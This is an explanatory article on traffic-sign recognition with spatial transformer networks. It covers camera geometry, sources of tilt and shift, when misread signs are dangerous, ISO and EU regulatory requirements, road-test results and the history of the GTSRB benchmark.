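# Traffic-sign recognition with spatial transformer networks: safety and robustness to rotation and translation

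## How a car reads a traffic sign, and why the sign appears tilted or off-centre

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding a traffic sign in a camera image and identifying its type. It entered production cars around 2009, at first only for round speed-limit signs. Today it is used in driver aids such as intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the system in new EU cars that shows the driver the speed limit and warns of speeding. It also gives driverless cars the rules for the road ahead. Signs carry their meaning in colours and small symbols, so cameras remain the dominant sensor for the task, while laser scanners and radar mostly help with position (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*).

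The camera rarely captures a sign upright, centred and straight on. A spatial transformer is a trainable module that predicts a geometric transformation from its input and applies it to that input. In a traffic-sign system, it can straighten and re-centre the image of a sign before a neural network classifies it. A network that contains one or more of these modules is a spatial transformer network (STN). Whether the module is worth including depends on how large the tilts and shifts are on real roads and which part of the system they come from.

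### One sign, from the camera to the dashboard

Take a round sign, 0.6 m across, that sets a limit of 80 km/h at the edge of a town, and a car that drives towards it at 50 km/h. A forward-facing camera high on the windscreen delivers a stream of images, or frames. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, an object of width W at distance Z has a width in the image of

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 the sign is 15 pixels wide at 40 m and 60 pixels wide at 10 m. The car covers the 30 m in between in about 2.2 seconds. At 30 frames per second that makes some 65 pictures of the same sign, and in two thirds of them the sign is less than 30 pixels wide. Longer lenses allow an earlier start. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chip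 maker Qualcomm, work with signs as small as 10 by 10 pixels at 200 m, which for a 0.6 m sign would take a focal length of roughly 3,300 pixels.

Each camera frame goes first to a detector, a neural network that outputs rectangles ("boxes") around likely signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete system that runs on a small computer in the car. Its detector locates signs but does not identify them. The software then widens each box by 20% of its width on either side, does the same vertically, cuts out the rectangle and resizes it to a fixed format. The resulting image, called the crop, contains one detected sign. The extra margin includes some of the sign's surroundings and reduces the harm from a badly placed box.

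A second network, the classifier, assigns the crop to one of this system's 41 sign types. The spatial transformer sits between the crop and the classifier, or among the classifier's own layers, and changes the picture before the classifier chooses a type. It cannot recover a sign that the detector missed. Some systems don't use separate crops because a single network outputs the box and the type together, so the module would need a different place in the design.

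A car seldom relies on a single crop to identify a sign. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same sign from frame to frame, and the system of Mishra and colleagues takes a vote over the last five classifications. Many cars then combine the camera's result with the limit in a digital map. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition* (2009) explains that the map still holds the limit when a lorry hides the sign, and the camera catches temporary signs that the map lacks. The car then displays the limit, warns a driver who exceeds it, or automatically holds the speed down. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) lists these as the three functions of ISA.

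### What the classifier computes

The classifier of Mishra and colleagues is a convolutional network (CNN), a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image. A filter is a grid of numbers, say 3 by 3. At every position, the network multiplies these nine numbers by the nine pixel values underneath and adds up the products to get the filter's response. A filter with positive numbers on the left and negative ones on the right responds strongly at a vertical edge and hardly at all on a plain surface. The responses at all positions form a feature map, which one layer of the network passes to the next. Filters in later layers work on these maps, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as the two loops of an 8.

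Many networks use pooling between layers to shrink the feature maps. A common version replaces each 2-by-2 block of values with the largest of the four. This keeps the strongest response in each block but loses some information about its exact position.

The last layer gives one raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

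Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "80", 3 for "30" and 0 for "stop". The softmax scores are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the system reports "80". These scores look like probabilities, but a high score does not prove that the reading is correct, because a network can give a wrong class a score of 0.99.

Training sets all the numbers in the filters. The network classifies crops whose true class is known, and a loss function measures the error, usually as L = −log p, where p is the softmax score of the true class. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each number w in the network, then adjusts w slightly to reduce the loss, using w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

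On a collection of ready-made crops, such as the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Mishra and colleagues use a stricter measure for video. They count a sign as correct only if the box overlaps it well enough and the label is right, and they divide by all the signs present, so every missed sign lowers the result. Their system reached 75.33% on recordings from Indian roads that included rain and unlit country roads. They also tested three earlier systems on still images and on the full videos those images came from, and detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos. Tilt and shift can explain only part of that drop, because the still-image set excludes frames with severe glare or blur.

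### The transformations, each with its matrix

Write a point of the picture as (x, y), measured from the centre of the crop, and append a 1, so that a 3-by-3 matrix can express a shift as well. With c = cos θ and d = sin θ, the matrices for shift, rotation and scaling are

$$T=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&t_x\\0&1&t_y\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad R=\begin{bmatrix}c&-d&0\\d&c&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad S=\begin{bmatrix}s_x&0&0\\0&s_y&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

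The matrix T moves every point by t_x pixels sideways and t_y pixels vertically. R turns the picture by the angle θ about its centre, and S stretches it by the factors s_x and s_y. Multiplying the matrices combines these steps, and the order affects the result. RT shifts the picture first and then turns it, so the shifted sign also moves around the centre.

An affine transformation is any combination of shift, rotation, scaling and shear. Shear slides each row of the picture sideways in proportion to its height, so that a square becomes a slanted parallelogram. Six numbers describe the whole family:

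$$A=\begin{bmatrix}a_{11}&a_{12}&t_x\\a_{21}&a_{22}&t_y\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Parallel lines stay parallel under every affine transformation. Perspective breaks this rule, as anyone knows who has looked along a railway track. The homography, the eight-number transformation that relates two perspective views of a flat object, fills in the bottom row:

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}h_{11}&h_{12}&h_{13}\\h_{21}&h_{22}&h_{23}\\h_{31}&h_{32}&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad x'=\frac{h_{11}x+h_{12}y+h_{13}}{h_{31}x+h_{32}y+1}$$

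and y′ follows in the same way from the second row. The division makes one side of the sign larger than the other. With h₃₁ = h₃₂ = 0 the denominator is 1 and the homography is affine.

### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

A classifier is invariant to rotating the crop of the 80 sign by 10 degrees if its output stays the same, that is, if f(gx) = f(x), where x is the crop and g is the rotation. An invariant classifier can still be wrong, for example if it reports "30" for both the original and the rotated crop.

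Equivariance means that the output changes in a known way when the input changes. A network that outputs the angle of the sign should give a value 10 degrees higher when the crop is turned by 10 degrees. Convolution is equivariant to shifts. If the sign moves three pixels to the right, the responses in the first feature map do too, apart from effects at the border. Convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter for vertical edges responds differently once the edge leans. Pooling adds a little invariance to shifts as long as the largest value stays inside its block, but a shift of a single pixel can move that value into the next block.

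Geometric robustness is the property that matters on the road. It means that the prediction stays correct for all transformations within a stated range, such as every rotation up to 15 degrees either way combined with every shift up to 10% of the sign's width. A claim of robustness without a range has no definite meaning. The spatial transformer is meant to achieve robustness through equivariance and invariance. Its estimate of the tilt must be equivariant, so that it grows by 10 degrees when the sign turns by 10 degrees. Only then is the corrected picture invariant, meaning that the classifier receives the same upright picture each time.

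### Shift and scale come from the detector's box

Errors in the box affect the classifier much more than the sign's position in the camera frame does, because the box moves with the sign. At 30 m the sign in the example is 20 pixels wide, so a box 2 pixels too far to the left shifts the sign within the crop by 10% of its width. The same 2 pixels are 13% of the sign's width at 40 m and about 3% at 10 m. A box of the wrong size changes the sign's scale. If the box is 24 pixels wide instead of 20, the sign fills only five sixths of the expected width after the software resizes the crop.

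Errors of this size are common. The usual test of a detector divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and accepts a ratio of 0.5 or more. A 20-pixel box of the right size still passes when it is 6 pixels to one side, nearly a third of the sign's width. Lazar and colleagues report an average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs with false boxes) of 0.86 at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which a sideways error of 3 pixels already fails, their score drops to 0.73. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it is 0.90 for objects more than about 96 pixels across and 0.51 for those below about 32 pixels. The 80 sign is below about 32 pixels for most of the car's approach.

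*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) offers a reason why the problem persists. To produce more exact boxes, a detector must search more candidate boxes, which leads to more false alarms, so the classification step has to tolerate some range of shifts. The detectors of 2017 are obsolete, but the scores from 2026 are consistent with this argument. Motion adds to the error at close range. At 50 km/h, the example sign grows by 5 pixels per second at 40 m and by 83 pixels per second at 10 m, where a box that lags one frame behind is almost 3 pixels too small.

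### Rotation comes from the camera or from the sign

When a camera rolls, or turns about its line of sight, an upright sign appears to lean by the same angle in the opposite direction. Cars roll slightly in bends and on sloping road surfaces. A car whose left and right wheels are 1.5 m apart leans by just under 4 degrees when the wheels on one side stand on a 10 cm kerb. Heavy luggage instead lifts the nose of the car, and one degree of this pitch moves the sign by about 17 pixels in the frame without turning it. Mazda's owner's manual page *Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* lists a tilted, heavily loaded car among the conditions in which recognition may fail, together with sharp turns, wrong tyre pressure and signs that are bent, warped, too high or too low.

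Larger angles come from the roadside, where a post may lean after a collision or a disc with a loose fixing may turn on its post, and nothing limits that angle to a few degrees. SlashGear's *How Does Your Car Know When The Speed Limit Changes?* also lists signs at odd angles as a cause of failed readings. A system can meet the EU's technical rules for ISA without recognising crooked signs, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) only requires it to recognise numerical speed-limit signs that stand as the national standard prescribes, show no significant damage such as bending, and remain in clear view for one second.

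Rotation also affects the bounding box, because detectors normally output upright rectangles. The tightest upright rectangle around a square sign tilted by 10 degrees is 16% wider than the sign, so the sign looks smaller in the crop as well as tilted. Round signs don't have this problem. *Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) proposes predicting the sign's outline instead, because in its simulations even a small rotation between two frames caused large errors when upright boxes were used to estimate the sign's position.

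### Perspective comes from an oblique view

In the pinhole model, a flat sign parallel to the image plane keeps its shape wherever it appears in the frame. Its shape changes when the sign is at an angle to the image plane, for example because the road bends before the sign, the car is turning at a junction, or the sign is twisted on its post. Turning a sign by an angle φ about its vertical axis reduces its width in the image to about cos φ of the original, which is 71% at 45 degrees and 34% at 70 degrees.

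*Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023) found that the detector YOLOv7 still recognised a stop sign with high confidence beyond 45 degrees and began to fail only past 70. But a stop sign is an easy case because few other signs share its shape and colours. The speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ in only one digit, and at 70 degrees the 20-pixel sign is 7 pixels wide, which leaves perhaps two pixels for each digit. Number plates are a closer comparison for these signs. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) found that all five models it tested read plates almost perfectly as long as the sideways and vertical viewing angles both stayed below 70 degrees. At extreme angles, accuracy dropped sooner for views from the side than from above, because a sideways view squeezes the digits together.

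Most of this distortion is affine. If a square sign 0.6 m wide is turned by 45 degrees, then at 40 m its nearer edge appears less than a fifth of a pixel taller than its farther edge, which is too small a difference for any classifier to use. At 10 m the sign is about 60 pixels tall and the difference is about 2.5 pixels. A full homography does not describe the image noticeably better than an affine map with six parameters until the sign is about this close. A homography only approximates the distortion of a bent or warped sign, because the panel is not flat.

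## When a misread sign is dangerous

A tilted or badly cropped sign is easier to misread, but the harm depends on what the car does with the reading. Suppose a classifier reads a 20 km/h sign outside a school as 70. A car that only displays the limit will show the wrong number on its dashboard, but a car whose cruise control adopts the limit as its target speed will accelerate past the school. The classifier's error is the same in both cases, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which car is dangerous.

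### What the reading controls

A misread speed limit is least dangerous when the car only displays it, because a driver who sees "70" outside a school may well ignore it. The European Commission requires an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system to show the limit it has determined at least whenever the car exceeds that limit.

When the system also gives speed warnings, reading a limit as too low causes a false alarm. In one of the permitted designs, a symbol starts to flash within 1.5 seconds, and a sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds, or sooner if the car is far above the misread limit. If the system reads the limit as too high, it stays silent, and the driver cannot tell this from the silence when the car is within the limit.

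Instead of a warning, the manufacturer may fit a speed control function. It cuts engine power when the car exceeds the limit, and in cars and vans it may also brake, at up to 3 m/s². The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. The function can only limit speed, so misreading a 20 sign as 70 leaves the driver without help but does not make the car go faster. Misreading a 70 sign as 20 is worse here, because a car doing 70 km/h could slow to 20 in just under five seconds, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

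Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car in front, can speed the car up if a sign is misread as a higher limit. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, defines a version in which the speed-limit function sets the cruising speed "with or without driver confirmation" (*Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, 2026). If the car asks for confirmation, the driver has to accept the misread limit before the car speeds up. Otherwise the car speeds up on its own and the driver has to notice and intervene, which nobody can do in a driverless car.

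The distance a car needs to stop gives an idea of what is at stake. With a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, a car at speed v needs

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of t = 1.5 s and a deceleration of a = 7 m/s², a car needs about 11 m to stop from 20 km/h and 56 m from 70 km/h. If a child steps into the road 20 m ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one reaches the child before it begins to brake.

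### Whether the classifier is safety-critical

A component is safety-critical if an error in it can lead to injury or death and nothing else in the car, including the driver, can be relied on to prevent that outcome. People disagree about whether traffic-sign classifiers meet the second condition.

The label matters for temporary signs that the map lacks. Radar cannot measure a speed limit, so the camera is often the car's only source for these signs. The camera's reading can also overrule the other sources. In the recitals to its ISA regulation (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose), the European Commission states that numerical speed-limit signs on the road should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. If a car follows this principle and its classifier misreads such a sign, the car will use the wrong limit even if its map is correct.

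The counterargument is that the classifier never acts alone, and the same recitals support it. They describe ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and state that the driver is responsible for obeying the traffic rules at all times and that the system is not expected to interpret speed limits better than an average human driver. They also identify a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable design. On this view, a misread sign makes only one of several inputs wrong, and a person who can see the road makes the final decision.

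These backups can fail in practice. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* ("How sign reading works in a car") reports a test drive in Prague with Hana Stolařová, who leads the development of sign reading at the car-parts supplier Valeo. She explains that each carmaker decides whether the system should trust the map or the camera more when they disagree. Most maps are not updated online, so disagreements are common enough to matter. During the drive, the system coped with a slightly bent 20 sign whose red rim had faded. It then read a "100" from a sticker on a bus at a stop. The car was in a town, which should have been enough for the system to reject that reading, but it did not. The developers could not immediately explain the error, which did not recur on a second drive.

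Radar and laser scanners can keep the car from hitting the vehicle ahead, whatever speed limit the classifier reports, but they can't indicate that the car should slow down before a bend or a school zone. By the time they detect a pedestrian, the car may be going too fast to stop in time.

The driver is the strongest backup as long as he is watching the road and controls the speed himself. The argument that backups will catch a misread sign therefore seems right for a display or a warning, and the classifier is hardly safety-critical there. The argument is weaker when the cruise control adopts the reading without the driver's confirmation, because he must then correct an action of the car instead of just disregarding a number. In a driverless car that takes its speed from the signs, the only backups left are the map and the other sensors, and the classifier is safety-critical unless the manufacturer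 can show that they catch its errors.

### Counting errors by their severity

Accuracy counts every error equally. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) compare two mistakes that classifiers often made in their experiments. Reading a 20 sign as 70 could make a car accelerate beyond a safe speed. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is much less harmful, since both signs mean the driver should watch for people in the road. Stolařová gives Auto.cz a similar example from Sweden, where a new drawing of the running children on the warning sign caused Volvo's camera to report roadworks, which also call for caution.

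Gao and colleagues build these differences into a score. They borrow a method from engineering, failure mode and effects analysis, in which the analyst lists what can go wrong and rates the probability and severity of each failure. For every pair of classes in GTSRB they judge how harmful it would be to mistake one for the other. A harmless confusion scores 0, a minor one 1, and one that could cause a serious accident 10. Let P_ij be the share of all test crops that belong to class i and that the network reads as class j, and let S_ij be the severity of that mistake. The severity-weighted error is then

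$$E_w=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\,S_{ij}$$

If every S_ij is 1, this is the ordinary error rate, or one minus the accuracy.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Two classifiers, A and B, each read 1,000 crops, 250 from each of four signs. Each cell gives A's count, then B's.

| True sign | Read as 20 | Read as 70 | Read as children | Read as cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 242 / 249 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
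| 70 | 4 / 1 | 246 / 249 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Children | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 246 / 236 | 4 / 14 |
| Cyclists | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 14 | 246 / 236 |

A makes 20 errors and B makes 30, so A is the more accurate classifier, at 98% against 97%. Now suppose that the reading sets the cruise control. Let a 20 read as 70 have severity 10, a 70 read as 20 severity 5 because of the sudden slowing, and a confusion between the two warning signs severity 1. Then

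E_w(A) = (8 · 10 + 4 · 5 + 8 · 1) / 1,000 = 0.108

E_w(B) = (1 · 10 + 1 · 5 + 28 · 1) / 1,000 = 0.043

By this measure A is two and a half times as dangerous as B. The ranking does not depend much on the exact weights. If reading a 70 sign as 20 always counts half as much as reading a 20 sign as 70, A remains the worse classifier as long as reading 20 as 70 counts more than about 2.4 times as much as mixing up the warning signs.

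The same thing happens with real networks, though on a smaller scale. Gao and colleagues combined three networks in several ways and tested each combination on half of the GTSRB test set, about 6,300 crops. The combination with 98.50% accuracy made 13 severe and 42 minor errors. Another reached only 98.40% but made 11 severe and 24 minor errors, so it had the lower weighted error. Its additional mistakes were all harmless. Ranking by accuracy and ranking by weighted error can therefore give different results, but a difference of two severe errors could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about which combination is safer.

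The severity scores are matters of judgement, and some look doubtful. The matrix treats misreading a stop sign as a general danger sign, or as an instruction to turn right, as harmless. A car that acts on either reading might not stop at the junction. E_w also depends on the mix of signs in the test set, which may not match the mix on the road. Using E_w for a real car would require setting the severities for the function that the reading controls and weighting each sign by how often the car will meet it.

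### What the ISO standards require

Carmakers can use three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to help handle these risks. The documents describe the work a manufacturer should do, and the evidence it should keep, before calling a system acceptably safe, but none of them sets a minimum accuracy for a sign classifier.

ISO 26262, first issued in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The manufacturer rates each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The sum of the three numbers determines the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 7 gives level A and a sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest. Sums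 below 7 call only for ordinary quality management.

The hazard that the car accelerates to 70 in a 20 zone could plausibly be rated S3 for the injuries and E3 for the time that cars spend in such zones. If nearly every driver could easily correct the car, controllability is C1, the sum is 7 and the level is A. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to C. So under the standard, too, the demands on a component depend on what it controls.

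Typical faults in a sign classifier would be a memory error that changes one of the network's filters, or a programming error that sends it the wrong crop. ISO 26262 requires the manufacturer to prevent such faults or detect them in time, with more rigour at higher safety integrity levels. At level C, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per ten million hours of operation. A network that misreads one sign in a hundred makes errors far more often than that even when its hardware and code work as intended, and ISO 26262 was not written for such errors.

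ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Foreseeable misuse would include a driver who relies on the displayed limit and stops looking at the signs. A tilted sign that leads to a wrong reading is, in the standard's terms, a triggering condition. The manufacturer has to identify such conditions, judge the harm they could cause, and then improve the function or restrict its use, for instance by requiring the driver to confirm a new cruising speed. The manufacturer must also look for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet, for example by driving long distances on varied roads, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

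Robustness to rotation and shift falls mainly under this standard. If sign posts on the intended roads lean by up to 15 degrees, a test that only goes up to 5 degrees misses a known triggering condition.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both approaches to machine learning in vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to translate a safety goal for the whole car into measurable requirements for the network. For example, "Do not exceed the limit in a school zone" might become a maximum rate at which the classifier reads 20 as a higher number, for all tilts and shifts within a stated range. The manufacturer also has to justify that the training and test data contain enough tilted, distant and badly framed signs. The specification calls for an analysis of the network's weaknesses, tests against the requirements, monitoring once the cars are on the road, and a written argument that connects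 the evidence to the safety goal. That argument would have to cover a spatial transformer as well as the classifier behind it, because a wrong correction can make a readable sign unreadable.

### How EU law treats the classifier

The ISO documents are not laws. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the EU's type approval procedure, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle against safety and environmental rules before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products, so one might expect it to add requirements for vehicles.

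The AI Act adds very little directly for cars. Vehicle legislation appears in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes that took effect in July 2026, shows the current list: the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a on tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The list does not include the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, so they do not directly bind the maker of a car's sign classifier.

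The Act's high-risk requirements can reach vehicles by another route. The European Commission's *Article 109* page quotes a paragraph that the Act adds to Article 11 of the EU's vehicle safety regulation. When the Commission writes technical rules under that article for AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the high-risk requirements, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 11 covers automated vehicles, while the duty to fit ISA comes from Article 6, so the addition affects the sign classifier in a driverless car but not the one behind a dashboard display.

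The July 2026 changes also redefined "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for assistance or convenience unrelated to safety. A classifier that sets the speed of a driverless car seems clearly to qualify. ISA is harder to classify because it assists the driver but exists to reduce speeding, and under the recitals much depends on the purpose the provider declares.

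### The accuracy test for ISA

For ISA, then, the accuracy requirement that counts is the one in the type-approval rules. The European Commission measures it by distance:

$$TP_D=\frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}}\cdot 100\%$$

Here d_total is the distance driven under a limit set by a sign or the national default, and d_correct is the part of that distance on which the system had the right limit. To pass, the system must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways together with similar fast roads. The test drive covers 400 km of public road. Each road type must make up at least a quarter of the drive, and at least 15% of the drive must be in darkness. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. The manufacturer must ensure that the system stays this reliable for 14 years after the car is built.

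A separate test checks whether the car reads individual signs correctly. The testers choose at least three speed-limit signs that are not in the car's map, and the display must show the right number no later than two seconds after the car passes each one. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m in that time. The car drives smoothly along the middle of its lane on a flat surface, past correctly placed signs, so the test excludes most of the tilt that a classifier would meet on an ordinary road. For the other numerical limits in the official catalogue of signs, the manufacturer may use documents to show compliance.

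### Thatcham's road test

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre funded by insurers, published a test in June 2026 that casts doubt on measuring accuracy by distance. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's staff drove three cars for more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) on varied British roads. They calculated the share of the distance over which the cars showed the right speed limit, much as the EU does. They also recorded whether the car showed the new limit each time it changed.

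| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's 90% threshold, which is measured by distance, yet the MG was wrong at about one in four speed-limit changes. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the adaptive cruise control follows them, and that drivers who see repeated errors switch the system off. It recommends that cars reject any value outside a country's legal limits, a simple check that would catch a reading of 100 mph but not a 20 mph sign read as 70.

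These figures measure whole systems, so 74.3% is not the accuracy of the MG's classifier alone. A car can show the wrong limit because the detector missed the sign, the map was out of date, or the software did not know where the limit ended. In the Czech Republic, many limits end at the next junction, but Auto.cz reports that cars keep warning drivers beyond it even after reading the sign correctly. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data were weaker. The published scores do not separate these causes, so they do not show how many errors came from tilted or off-centre signs.

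The gap between the two scores is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a 400 km route has 100 changes of limit, and that the system misses 25 of them and shows the wrong limit for 1 km each time. It is then right on 375 of 400 km, or 93.75%, and passes the EU's overall threshold. By limit change it scores 75%. In general, if a system misses m of n changes on a route of length L, and each miss lasts for an average distance ℓ,

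distance score = 1 − mℓ / L,  event score = 1 − m / n

Each short error lowers a distance-based score only slightly, even when there are many. On the same route, the system could adopt all 100 new limits 400 m late and still score exactly 90%. Such a system would be unlikely to pass, however, because the EU also requires testers to check that it adopts each new limit within a reasonable distance of where it applies.

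Scoring by distance also gives the least weight to some of the places where an error matters most. A 20 zone that runs for 300 m past a school makes up less than 0.1% of a 400 km route. If each limit change counts equally, the zone counts as much as a 30 km stretch of motorway. That is a good reason to use both scores. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), an earlier version of its rules, proposed awarding two points for more than 80% by distance and another two for more than 80% by event. The MG would have earned only the first two. Al-Ani would require 90% by event, which only the BMW reached.

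Neither score accounts for the size of an error. A car that shows 30 in a 20 zone is marked down as much as one that shows 70. Al-Ani told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The BMW made the fewest errors of the three cars, but a score weighted by severity might still rank it below the Tesla.

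## The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

GTSRB is the standard test for the classifier alone, whereas Thatcham's scores are for whole cars. It is a collection of pre-cropped sign images that the Institut für Neuroinformatik at Ruhr University Bochum built for a competition in 2011. The best-known accuracy figures for spatial transformers on traffic signs come from GTSRB. The usefulness of these figures depends on how much tilt and shift the crops contain, and on how small a difference between two classifiers can be detected with the test images.

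### From ten hours of video to 51,839 crops

To make the collection, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) recorded about 10 hours of video at 25 frames per second while driving on different types of German road. They drove in March, October and November 2010, always by day. Annotators then used special software to draw a box around each sign in the full camera images and give it a class. This produced 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes.

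A track is the series of images of one physical sign taken as the car drives past it. A slow pass produced up to about 250 nearly identical images and a fast one as few as 5, so signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs, would have dominated the collection. The organisers therefore dropped tracks with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than 9 tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 43 classes and 1,728 physical signs.

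Dropping the short tracks probably made the task easier. At 25 frames per second, 30 images take 1.2 seconds, so the dataset excludes any sign that was in view for less time. A sign just after a bend, which comes into view late and at an angle, is more likely to be excluded than one on a straight road.

The classes vary widely in size. The 50 km/h limit has 3,000 images from 100 signs, while the 20 km/h limit has 270 images from 9. Speed limits make up about a third of the collection.

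The organisers randomly assigned whole tracks within each class to the training or test set, so that no physical sign appears in both. The training set has 39,209 images, one image short of 1,307 full tracks. The test set has 12,630 images, exactly 421 tracks, shuffled so that neighbouring images give no hint of the class. Only 60 test images show a 20 km/h limit, and they come from two signs, so any claim about how well a classifier reads the sign outside the school in the earlier example is based on those two signs.

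The Institut für Neuroinformatik's dataset page lists image sizes from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, while Stallkamp and colleagues list sign sizes from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. The 15-pixel minimum must refer to the signs, because every image includes a border of at least 5 pixels, so a 15-pixel sign needs an image about 25 pixels wide.

### The 2011 competition

The competition began online in January 2011, with an earlier test set and three days to submit results. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, report that a few teams flooded the leaderboard with what looked like small variations of the same method. Choosing the variation with the best test score partly fits the method to the test images, so the score will overstate its accuracy on new ones. The organisers responded by limiting each team to ten submissions. They later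 published the test labels and added the test images to the training set.

The competition's final took place at a conference in August 2011 and used new images. Each team could make one submission and had about 80 minutes of computing time, according to the competition's website, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*.

Dan Cireșan and his colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA won with 99.46%, or 68 errors. Their entry was a committee of 25 convolutional networks. Each had three convolutional layers, with pooling after each, and two further layers that combined the results into 43 scores. The team trained them on five versions of the pictures, the original and four with adjusted contrast, and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled every training image each time a network saw it. To classify a crop, the committee averages the networks' softmax scores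 for each class c,

$$\bar p_c=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}p_c^{(k)}$$

and reports the class with the highest average. If one network confuses 30 with 80 on a blurred crop and the others do not, the average usually comes out right. The price is computing time: 25 networks have to process every crop.

Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University had the second-best machine entry, at 98.31% accuracy. Their single network passed feature maps from both early and late layers to its final classifier, which could then use fine detail and overall shape together. A random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote, came next with 96.14%.

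The organisers also tested people, dividing the final test set among 32 volunteers, about 400 images each. The volunteers saw each image in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, then clicked on the class they recognised. On average, they got 98.84% right. Because some had harder images than others, this average does not measure how well a good reader can do. The organisers therefore gave eight people the same 500 images and had the best of them classify all 12,630 over several sessions. That person got 99.22% right. Later papers often confuse the two numbers. For example, *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) calls 98.84% the best human performance.

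The 2011 paper's results for the online stage include a third figure for human accuracy, 99.81%, which must be a misprint. Volunteers in that stage misread 2.6% of the speed-limit signs, which make up a third of the images, so their overall accuracy cannot have exceeded about 99.1%.

By group of signs, the results in the final were as follows, in per cent.

| Signs | Committee | Best person | Sermanet and LeCun |
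|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 98.61 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.87 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 94.44 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 97.18 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.03 |
| Unique shapes | 99.22 | 100.00 | 98.63 |

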